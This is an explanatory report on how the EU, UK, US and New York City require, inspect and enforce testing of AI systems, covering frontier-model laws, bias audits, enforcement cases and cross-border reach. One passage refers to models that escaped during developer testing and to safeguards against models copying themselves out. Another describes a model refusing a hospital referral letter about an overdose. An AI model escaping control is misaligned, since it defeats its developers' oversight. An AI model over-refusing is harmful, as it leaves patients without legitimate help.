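The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before and after release. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The institute concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. It argues that state-backed testers are especially well placed to judge risks to national security.

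The institute can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. If its testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could warn the developer and ministers, but no British regulator has a specific power to keep the model off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute praises the testers' technical ability but says their work is disconnected from regulation, according to MLex.

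The UK government's proposed addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make some testing compulsory, but it wouldn't create a general system of approval before release.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

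Before releasing a new model, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and how far outsiders took part. In practice, the developer has to make some assessment, but it can choose the methods because the law doesn't prescribe a test, a pass mark or an outside evaluator. A developer that skips a demanding test it promised breaks the law, even though it might have complied by promising an easier one.

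The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

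The Texas, Illinois and Colorado laws described earlier regulate particular uses or effects of AI. None requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks or publish a safety framework.

### Federal agreements and bills

No US federal statute requires developers to have general-purpose models tested. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a testing institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, access to their major models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The agreements are voluntary and give the center no power to stop a release.

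The Senate bill under negotiation could change this by letting the government block unsafe models. Stan reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Republican Ted Cruz said the talks covered biological and nuclear threats.

| Measure | Must anyone test the model? | Can the government stop a release? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
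|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, the provider | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, the provider and usually outsiders | Adds no power of its own | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
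| US federal testing agreements | No | No | Voluntary |
| Senate AI safety bill | Undecided | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Under negotiation in September; no published text |

### Who should run the tests

Supporters of independent or state-run testing point out that developers choose their own tests and lose money when they postpone a release. According to Uuk, the three campaign groups that want the EU to check developers' declarations also want the Commission to be ready to escalate from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

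One objection is delay. Twenty business days is about four weeks, and a regulator with few specialists could take much longer if it had to test every new version. The experts behind the Code recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Another objection is the risk of leaks, since criminals would most want to steal the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, but they then depend on the company's equipment and staff.

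Opponents also fear that compulsory tests would protect large companies from smaller competitors. This objection is weak against SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger in the EU, where the computing threshold could eventually cover many smaller developers. British ministers also worry that foreign companies would withhold their best models.

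A power to block releases seems justified for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, provided the developer can release the model if the regulator hasn't objected by a short deadline. But even a strict test before release wouldn't have prevented the summer's break-ins, because the models escaped while their developers were testing them. Preventing another escape requires secure test environments and checks during development. The Code requires its signatories to have both, including lighter evaluations throughout development and protection against models that try to copy themselves out.

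### What an employer or hospital still has to test

A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still rank women's CVs unfairly. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, but it isn't one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Even a developer that checks for bias won't have tested the model with the Paris employer's job descriptions or applicants. The Code's safety chapter also applies only to models, not to the AI systems that other companies build with them.

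Safeguards can cause errors. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons might refuse to process a referral letter about an overdose. The model's developer could count that refusal as a success even though it is a dangerous error for the hospital, so the hospital needs to include such letters in its own test.

Article 53 requires developers to give companies that build on their models, such as the CV firm, enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The firm might learn from this that a model works less well in French, but not how often it overlooks a qualified French applicant.

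Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this information unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that builds on an exempt model may therefore have to find the model's weaknesses itself. If a developer withholds information it must provide, the firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. An employer that only buys the finished tool can't use that procedure, so it has to rely on its contract with the firm.

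## Inspections, penalties and the record so far

A company that skips a required test saves time and money unless it is caught. The EU has given its authorities wide powers to check, but they can't enforce the testing duties for high-risk systems until those duties start in December 2027. New York City's consumer agency has weaker powers but has been able to use them since July 2023. Its record is the best evidence so far of how employers respond to a compulsory bias test.

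| Enforcer | Can it demand test records? | Can it retest the system? | Can it stop its use? | Maximum fine | Can affected people sue? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No express right under the AI Act; yes for discrimination | Powers in force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
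| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, plus daily penalties | As above | As above |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Yes | Can inspect it or order an expert report | Yes, if it uses personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Yes | In force |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (Great Britain) | Yes, in an investigation | No specific power | Through a court | None for discrimination | Yes | In force |
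| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (UK) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited in England and Wales, after a conviction | Yes, if a faulty device injures them | In force |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Yes | Can have experts analyse it | Through a settlement, order or court | None for most first violations | Not under the FTC Act | In force |
| US state attorneys general | Yes | Can have experts analyse it | Through a settlement or court | Varies by state | Depends on the law | In force |
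| New York City's consumer agency | Yes | No specific power | Through a court | $1,500 per violation per day | Not under Local Law 144; yes for discrimination | In force |

### An inspection under the AI Act

Suppose a rejected applicant in Paris complains in 2029 that the new CV tool ranks women too low. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority can demand the firm's technical file and the model's training and test data, and run its own tests. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and the documents and tests haven't settled the question.

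If the authority finds that the tool breaks the rules and threatens applicants' rights, it can order the firm to correct or withdraw it, usually within 15 working days. Retraining and retesting a ranking model could easily take longer, so the firm might have to suspend the tool in the meantime. If the firm does nothing, the authority can ban the tool from the national market.

Inspections and penalties require a functioning authority. EU member states had to appoint theirs by 2 August 2025, but most missed the deadline, and the EU acknowledged the delay when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Each authority also has to compete with AI companies to recruit people who can judge a bias test.

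An equality body can use Article 77 to see the firm's test results. Since the 2026 amendments, it has to ask the market surveillance authority for them, and the authority must get the documents from the firm or the employer if it doesn't already have them. This adds a step, but the equality body no longer needs to work out which company holds them. If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test.

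The applicant has no express right to damages under the AI Act, although she can sue the employer for discrimination. Consumer organisations may be able to help some people. Since 27 July 2026 they have had the power to enforce the Act through collective court actions. Someone refused a loan by a credit model is clearly a consumer, but a job applicant may not be.

### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Office would handle the complaint against the firm if one company had developed both the CV tool and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products.

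The AI Office's exclusive authority covers the employer only if the employer belongs to the same group as the provider. Otherwise, one complaint could involve two supervisors, with the AI Office checking the provider's tests and the French authority checking how the employer used the tool. A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

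Under Article 75a, officials from the AI Office can:

- enter a company's premises in the EU
- examine and copy its records
- question its staff
- seal rooms and records during the inspection
- order the company to explain its system and give access to it
- order it to preserve data and documents

The AI Office could recheck a bias test in full only if it sent the last of these orders before the provider deleted its ethnicity data.

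The company can offer binding commitments to fix the problem, and the AI Office can then close the case without finding a violation. Otherwise, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings, gives it a chance to respond and then decides. In either case, it must publish its decision and name the company. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

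Article 75c also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion takes in €10 million a day, so it could owe up to €500,000 for each day it refuses an inspection or ignores an order. Because a daily penalty keeps growing, it gives the company a continuing reason to cooperate, while a fixed fine gives it little reason once it has decided to pay. A national authority would need a similar power under its own country's law.

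### How large the EU fines can be

Article 99 sets the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, for AI practices that the Act bans. A provider that fails to test a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. The fine for giving an authority false or incomplete information is up to €7.5 million or 1%. For large companies, the limit is whichever figure is higher.

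The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. If the CV firm has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for skipping the tests is €600,000, while a competitor with a turnover of €2 billion could owe €60 million. The 2026 amendments extended this protection to small mid-caps for the two lower tiers of fine. They also allowed fines for suppliers that withhold the technical help Article 25 requires them to give a new provider.

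Article 99 doesn't set a maximum fine for a deployer that skips its fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty will depend on each country's rules. The AI Office can impose the €15 million or 3% fine for breaches that the article doesn't list, but it supervises few of the banks and town halls that must write these assessments. Each member state also decides whether to fine its public bodies, so a French ministry that never assessed the CV tool might pay nothing.

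### British regulators

The ICO can demand documents, inspect how an organisation handles personal data and order it to stop. Such an order would shut down the London employer's CV tool, which can't rank applicants without their data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO make an organisation commission a report from an approved expert. The maximum fine for failing to write a data protection impact assessment is £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, half the maximum for using the data unfairly.

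The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate an employer it suspects of discrimination and demand evidence. It can also check whether a public body has met its equality duty and order that body to comply. It can't fine an employer for discriminating. An employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation to an applicant who wins a discrimination case, so private claims are probably the greater financial risk for the employer.

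The medicines regulator can order a manufacturer to stop selling or recall diagnostic software, and breaking the device rules is a crime. A hospital or patient who doubts a product's test results can therefore complain to that regulator. A job applicant in the UK has to persuade either a data regulator or an equality regulator to look into a recruitment tool, and neither regulator has a specific duty to check the tool's accuracy.

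### American enforcers

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand a company's records, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban. It normally seeks an order, and can then ask a court for penalties if the company breaks the order.

State attorneys general enforce similar bans under state law. According to *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), they can also enforce some federal laws, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and several have hired staff who left federal agencies.

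Applicants who sue can obtain an employer's records. But if they win a disparate-impact case under Title VII, they can get only lost pay or a court order, not punitive damages or damages for distress. Lawyers therefore find a single applicant's claim unattractive and have more reason to take a case that covers thousands.

### What New York found, and didn't find

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers during the first months of Local Law 144. The students found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices from 13. New York has no central register of audits, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had great difficulty locating them for *Auditing the Audits*. They had found 116 by early November 2024.

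These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some didn't use a covered tool, and some may have emailed the notice to applicants. Others may have decided that their software carried too little weight in hiring for the law to apply, or obtained an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't tell whether one that published nothing was required to comply.

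Nearly all the published audits in their study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been reasonably fair, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may consider breaking the law "less risky" than publishing evidence for a discrimination claim. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are in general.

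The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results on 2 December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

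The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the way the company posted the results. One company could account for several of these. But the sample came from lists of companies that had already published audits, so it left out every employer that had published nothing. If the department missed problems in published audits, it was unlikely to find those employers.

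The department made little use of its investigation procedure or its agreement with the city's technology office for expert help. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department didn't consistently ask for this help even when deciding whether a tool was covered.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to correct the complaints process, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to find out why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the possible violations the auditors had found.

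The department seems to have the power to investigate on its own initiative, as the comptroller said, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power. The department reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

Since the audit, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money, staff and technical expertise. In autumn 2026 Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, though most of the recent initiatives it describes concern pricing,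 subscriptions and customer service.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Hoodline describes a separate bill to create a city AI office, which would run an online complaints portal and recommend enforcement action. None of these accounts mentions a fine under Local Law 144, so employers still can't tell from past cases how the city would punish a missing audit.

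### Two companies that didn't test

In two other American cases, enforcers used general laws against companies that had failed to test their systems. Levine's bureau at the FTC handled the first, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't test the software's accuracy before using it or ask its two suppliers whether they had. It filled the database with tens of thousands of images, many of them of poor quality, and didn't track how often the system was wrong. The system produced thousands of false matches, with more in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Staff followed customers, searched them and called the police.

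Rite Aid could have discovered much of this through a simple trial, by running the software in a few stores without acting on the alerts and having staff compare each alert with the stored photograph. Some alerts matched customers to people whose alleged offences had happened thousands of miles away, which should have been a warning even without a trial.

The December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. For a company that has invested in its own model, losing it could cost more than a fine. But Rite Aid had used the technology from 2012 to 2020, so the order came three years after it stopped.

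The second case concerned Earnest, a student loan company that used AI to decide who could borrow and at what price. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions.

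One of the model's inputs was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. If two applicants had the same income and credit history, but the default rate was 4% for the first applicant's college and 12% for the second's, the second applicant could get a worse loan. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest could have checked for this by comparing each group's approval rates with and without the input.

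The settlement required Earnest to drop this input and a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Gray and colleagues report that Earnest must also run fair-lending tests on all its AI lending models and set up an internal team to oversee them. Massachusetts therefore used a settlement to impose a testing duty that no statute had clearly imposed on the company.

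Neither case establishes that failing to test is unlawful by itself. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and in both cases the enforcer alleged actual harm and several other failures. The legal basis for similar cases has also narrowed. The FTC has given up disparate-impact cases, though it could still pursue a shop that accuses customers based on untested software. The Massachusetts case relied partly on federal credit law, whose main regulation stopped covering disparate impact in July 2026. A state bringing a similar case now would need to rely more on its own law.

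### Why violations stay hidden

New York lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and doesn't require them to disclose their decision. US federal agencies have also exempted many of their own systems. The EU's register of exempted systems partly solves this problem, but it won't include a general chatbot that an employer sets up to rank CVs without realising that this makes the employer a provider.

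Regulators can rely on complaints to find faults that people notice, such as a shop overcharging them. Rejected applicants, however, don't see how the decision was made. Rite Aid didn't tell customers that it used facial recognition and discouraged staff from mentioning it. From December 2027, EU employers will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. This should lead to more complaints, but not about patterns that no single applicant can see.

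The fines in New York also give employers little reason to disclose information. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Their figure may be too low, because the law treats each failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation. An employer that notified none of its 500 applicants for one vacancy could in theory owe $250,000, even at $500 per violation.

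The chance of being caught matters more than the exact maximum fine. If an employer puts the chance of a $547,500 fine at 2% a year, the expected cost is about $11,000. At 20%, it would be about $110,000. New York could raise the chance cheaply by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, why. An employer that now stays silent would have to comply, explain its exemption or lie to the city.

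### Whether a new rule needs more time

The department's former commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, defended its approach to the city council in June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the bias audit was a new concept, that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no extra money for the work when the law passed. It had therefore taken an "education-first approach", with public hearings, guidance and meetings with businesses, auditors and civil rights groups.

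This is a fair account of the first year. Few auditors had done this work before, and many employers didn't know whether the law applied to them. A company fined for misreading an unclear rule learns little more than it would from a phone call, and the fine may lead other companies to hide their tools.

Cooperation can also uncover problems that regulators relying on fines would miss, because a company expecting a fine would probably show inspectors less. In 2024 the ICO published the results of voluntary audits of several makers of AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with protected characteristics, and that some guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

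The ICO knew which companies made the tools and examined how the tools worked, whereas New York's department mostly waited for employers to identify themselves. Two years after enforcement began, the department still didn't want to find out why almost nobody complained, and more time won't fix that. A cooperative approach suits employers that have published an audit with mistakes in it, since they have shown they are willing to comply. For employers that use a covered tool and have no audit, the city should set a short deadline and then impose fines. Otherwise, employers that paid for an audit and published an awkward result are worse off than those that ignored the law.

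## Reusing evidence and enforcing duties across borders

When the CV firm replaces its ranking model in 2028, its customers in Paris, London and New York will all need evidence about the new version. The firm will already have written a technical file for the EU. Much of it will help the London employer, but very little will satisfy New York City's audit rule.

### What the three employers can share

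The table shows whether each document would serve its purpose in each city. In Paris, the firm's duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027. The duty to write a data protection impact assessment already applies in Paris and London, and New York's audit duty is also in force.

| Evidence | Who is responsible | Paris | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation report | Firm | Serves | Needs changes: add tests on British CVs | Needs changes: show that scores predict performance in the employer's own jobs |
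| Bias results | Firm | Serves | Needs changes: add groups missing from the French test | Can't be reused as the audit |
| Data description | Firm | Serves | Serves, for the same version | Needs changes: describe the data used in the audit |
| Impact assessment | Employer | Serves | Needs changes: local facts and UK safeguards | Can't be reused: no city rule asks for one |
| Monitoring plan | Firm | Serves | Serves, though no general law requires it | Needs changes: collect the data for the next audit |
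| Published audit summary | Employer | Can't be reused as proof of compliance | Can't be reused as proof of compliance | Serves for one year |

The bias results are hard to reuse because the three places divide people into different groups. New York's audit covers sex and ethnicity. A French test will often cover sex and age, because employers there rarely record ethnicity. The London employer can ask about ethnicity, but the British census has no Hispanic category. It also counts Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people separately, while the New York audit puts them all in one Asian group. A firm that stores only the broad American categories can't work out the British ones later.

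Accuracy results depend on local applicants too. Suppose the firm pools CVs from all three cities, and recruiters pick 200 applicants they would interview. The firm's pass mark is 170.

| City | Applicants worth interviewing | Found by the tool | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| London | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Paris | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The tool passes overall but performs badly in Paris. Only 20 suitable applicants were assessed there, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 39% to 78%, but all of it is below the pass mark. An employer should therefore ask for results from its own country, even when the overall figure is good.

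The duties also fall on different organisations. The firm must test the tool for the EU, while the employers in London and New York are responsible for their own hiring. The New York auditor must be independent of the firm, so the firm's own bias results can't replace the audit, even if they are more thorough. But the firm can add the New York audit to its EU file as extra evidence.

A further problem is that the New York employer publishes its impact ratios, while the EU technical file is confidential. A lawyer in Paris can read the New York summary and ask why the tool's French results would be any better. American applicants who sue can also demand test reports that the firm wrote for the EU, although a court can limit who sees them. It would be difficult to explain to a jury why the public ratio was 0.87 if the confidential file showed a gap among qualified applicants.

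The cheapest sensible approach is to run one core test for each version of a system, then calculate the figures each city needs from local data. Employers should keep that data long enough for later audits. The AI Act requires them to keep a system's logs for at least six months, but an employer that deleted its logs after six months everywhere could lose half the data for its next yearly audit in New York. Employers should also check national employment law, because the Act lets EU member states adopt rules that protect workers better.

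### Which foreign companies the laws reach

The AI Act covers any provider that sells a system in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", as quoted by Osborne Clarke. If a New York company uses AI to rank applicants at its head office and sends the shortlist to managers in Paris, the Act applies. It probably doesn't apply if a London employer uses AI to rank people who live in Lyon for a job in London, because the employer uses the output in London.

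The Act's reach is less clear when a customer uses a product somewhere its maker didn't expect. The preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which is narrower than the article itself. If a firm sold its tool only for American jobs and a customer's Paris branch started using the rankings, the firm could cite the preamble to argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

| Law | When it reaches a foreign company | Local representative required? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
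|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | It sells a system in the EU, or someone uses the output there | Yes, for providers | Enacted; first duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR | It offers goods or services to people in the UK, or monitors their behaviour | Usually | In force |
| Equality Act 2010 | The job has a strong enough connection with Great Britain | No | In force |
| Title VII | The job is in the US, or an American works abroad for a US-controlled employer | No | In force |
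| New York City Local Law 144 | The job belongs to an office in the city | No | In force |
| British and US medical-device laws | It sells the device there | Yes | In force |

More than one of these laws can apply to the same vacancy. A New York company that considers an American for its Paris office may have to comply with Title VII as well as French and EU law.

### Someone in the EU to answer for the tests

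If the CV firm's only office is in London, Article 22 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells a high-risk system there. The representative checks that the firm has written the technical file and carried out the conformity assessment. The representative also keeps the file available for 10 years and gives it to authorities on request, along with any logs the firm controls.

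The representative doesn't have to repeat the tests or judge whether they were good enough. If it has reason to think the firm is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the market surveillance authority why. The firm would then have to find a replacement, which gives the representative some influence. But the firm also pays the representative, which gives it a reason not to check the firm's compliance too closely.

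A French company that resells the tool under the London firm's name is an importer, and must check the paperwork, the CE mark and the appointment of a representative. It can't sell the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the tool breaks the rules. When the London firm sells directly online, there may be no importer, so the enforcing authority can turn only to the representative and the customers. Public authorities also can't use a high-risk system if they find it is missing from the EU register.

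### What happened with Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. Its dealings with European regulators show what can happen when a company has no office or assets in Europe.

In May 2022 the UK's ICO fined Clearview, which by then had no British customers, £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* that the alleged breaches included failing to tell people that Clearview was processing their data. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned the ICO's decisions. It accepted that the processing was connected with monitoring people in the UK, but held that data-protection law didn't cover services for foreign police and governments.

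The ICO won its appeal on three of four grounds in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), serving foreign law enforcement doesn't put a company outside UK data-protection law. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2025) considers the ruling important for overseas companies that help their customers process data about people in the UK. The ruling didn't make the fine payable, though. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the case went back to the lower tribunal, which had yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law.

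Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company hadn't obeyed the French regulator's order. The Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb complained that Clearview was ignoring the EU authorities. As far as is publicly known, none of the five countries had collected any money by then. Courts generally don't enforce another country's fines, so a regulator needs the company to have something within its reach, such as a bank account or an office.

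Regulators can reach a foreign company's local customers more easily than the company itself. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined too. It also said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable.

The Clearview cases show that a regulator can have legal authority over a company and still be unable to collect a fine from it. The CV firm would be in a weaker position than Clearview because it wants to keep its customer in Paris. It would lose that business if a French order banned the tool, even if France never collected a fine. The Clearview cases concern data protection, however, and no regulator fined the company for failing to test its software. They therefore don't show whether a court would accept a foreign provider's choice of bias metric, or whether an authority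 could make the provider repeat a test.

### British assessors after Brexit

The CV firm can assess its own tool, but makers of diagnostic software and some biometric systems need a notified body to assess theirs. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessor from outside the EU can do this work only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the requirements for EU bodies or equivalent ones.

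British assessors lost their status as EU notified bodies when the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, and the EU–UK trade agreement didn't restore it. A British company can still set up a subsidiary in the EU and have a member state designate it as a notified body. BSI, for example, certifies medical devices for the EU market through its Dutch company. This works for a large organisation but is expensive for a small testing laboratory, whose staff may be just as competent.

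Recognition is easier in the other direction. Great Britain accepts many products with the EU's CE mark, including medical devices under transitional rules. New York City does not restrict where a bias auditor is based, so a London auditor could examine the New York employer's hiring.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows many EU product rules under the Windsor Framework, the part of the Brexit settlement that avoids a hard border with Ireland. On 10 November 2026, the EU and the UK adopted a decision on adding the AI Act to those rules, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026).

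Only part of the Act was meant to apply in Northern Ireland. The draft in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (Council of the European Union, 2025) covers conditions for selling products, and for putting them into service where this affects the free movement of products. Under that wording, a company selling lung-cancer software in Belfast would have to meet the Act's testing requirements once those take effect. The CV tool is probably covered too, since the Act treats software as something a provider places on the market with a CE mark. But a provider could argue that online recruitment software is a service with little effect on trade in products.

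A Belfast employer's own duties, such as monitoring the tool, are harder to fit into that wording because they concern use after the sale. The draft also leaves out the article that lets consumer groups enforce the Act through collective court actions.

The Council considered that six of the Act's amendments to older product laws applied automatically in Northern Ireland. The UK's Department for Transport disagreed about the amendment on ship equipment, which it expected to have little or no practical effect.

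Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, warned in 2025 that AI companies in Northern Ireland would face stricter rules than their competitors in Great Britain. He also called the change arguably more symbolic than necessary, since any company planning to sell in the EU would have to comply anyway. The extra cost therefore falls mainly on companies that sell in Northern Ireland but not in the EU, which may include English firms that have one customer in Belfast and haven't realised that EU rules could apply.

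Two related laws complicate the position. AI requirements for machinery will come through EU machinery law. The Northern Ireland Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee (2026) opened an inquiry into that change in August. The EU and the UK also put off a decision on the Cyber Resilience Act. Compliance with that law can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules in the EU, but it isn't clear whether this will help a provider selling only in Northern Ireland.

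### Obstacles to checking a foreign system

**Models hosted abroad.** The Paris employer may open the CV tool in a browser while the model runs on a server in Virginia. French officials can't inspect that server without American help, but they can demand documents and send test CVs through the tool. They should send some of the CVs through an ordinary customer's account, because a provider could give officials a better version than customers get.

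The firm might sell a French-language model in Paris and an English one in London, or give the New York employer an update first. A report that names only the product doesn't show which version the firm tested. Every report should identify the model version, language and settings tested, so that a customer can compare them with its own.

**Limits on sharing data.** CVs contain personal data, so a company that sends them from Paris to an auditor in New York needs a legal basis for the transfer. A provider can't share ethnicity data that it collects for bias testing under the AI Act, so the auditor would have to work from group totals.

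**Trade secrets.** The CV firm can't withhold test documents from an EU authority just because they are confidential, since the authority must protect them. But a company that supplies part of the tool can cite trade secrets when another business asks for technical help. An EU authority can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. If a French authority found that the tool ranked older applicants unfairly, the ICO might not receive the test results, and the London employer could keep using the same model. The employer's contract should require the CV firm to report any order from a regulator in any country.

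### American trade pressure

The US government treats some EU digital rules as barriers to trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December, the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including SAP and Spotify.

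These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act. The EU also had practical reasons to postpone the high-risk duties. Trade pressure could still affect enforcement. The Commission is responsible for both trade policy and the AI Office, and it could avoid a dispute by asking an American provider for more documents instead of fining it. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because a slow investigation looks much the same whether officials are being careful or avoiding a dispute.

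The American elections may have reduced the pressure. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump will make one easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to work with the new Congress but expects it to take time. Much of the discussion concerns dangerous frontier models, so even a successful agreement might not help a company that has to test recruitment software three times.

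### Should countries accept each other's tests?

Under a typical mutual recognition agreement, each side keeps its own rules but accepts the other's assessors. For example, a British body would test a facial recognition system against the EU AI Act, and the EU would accept its certificate. A more ambitious agreement would treat the rules themselves as equivalent, so a product approved in one market could be sold in the other without meeting a second set of requirements.

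Accepting foreign assessors would save money and add capacity. The EU may not have enough notified bodies when the duties for AI in products start in August 2028, and British bodies have assessed medical devices for decades. Companies would also have less reason to repeat a sound test just because the laboratory is in another country. Small providers would gain most because they are less able to afford a second assessment.

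The main objection to accepting foreign assessments is that a government can't easily discipline an assessor in another country. If a lenient foreign assessor attracted companies with weak products, the EU would depend on that assessor's government to act. The EU would also get little in return from the UK or the US, which have no general approval system for high-risk AI that European assessors could work in.

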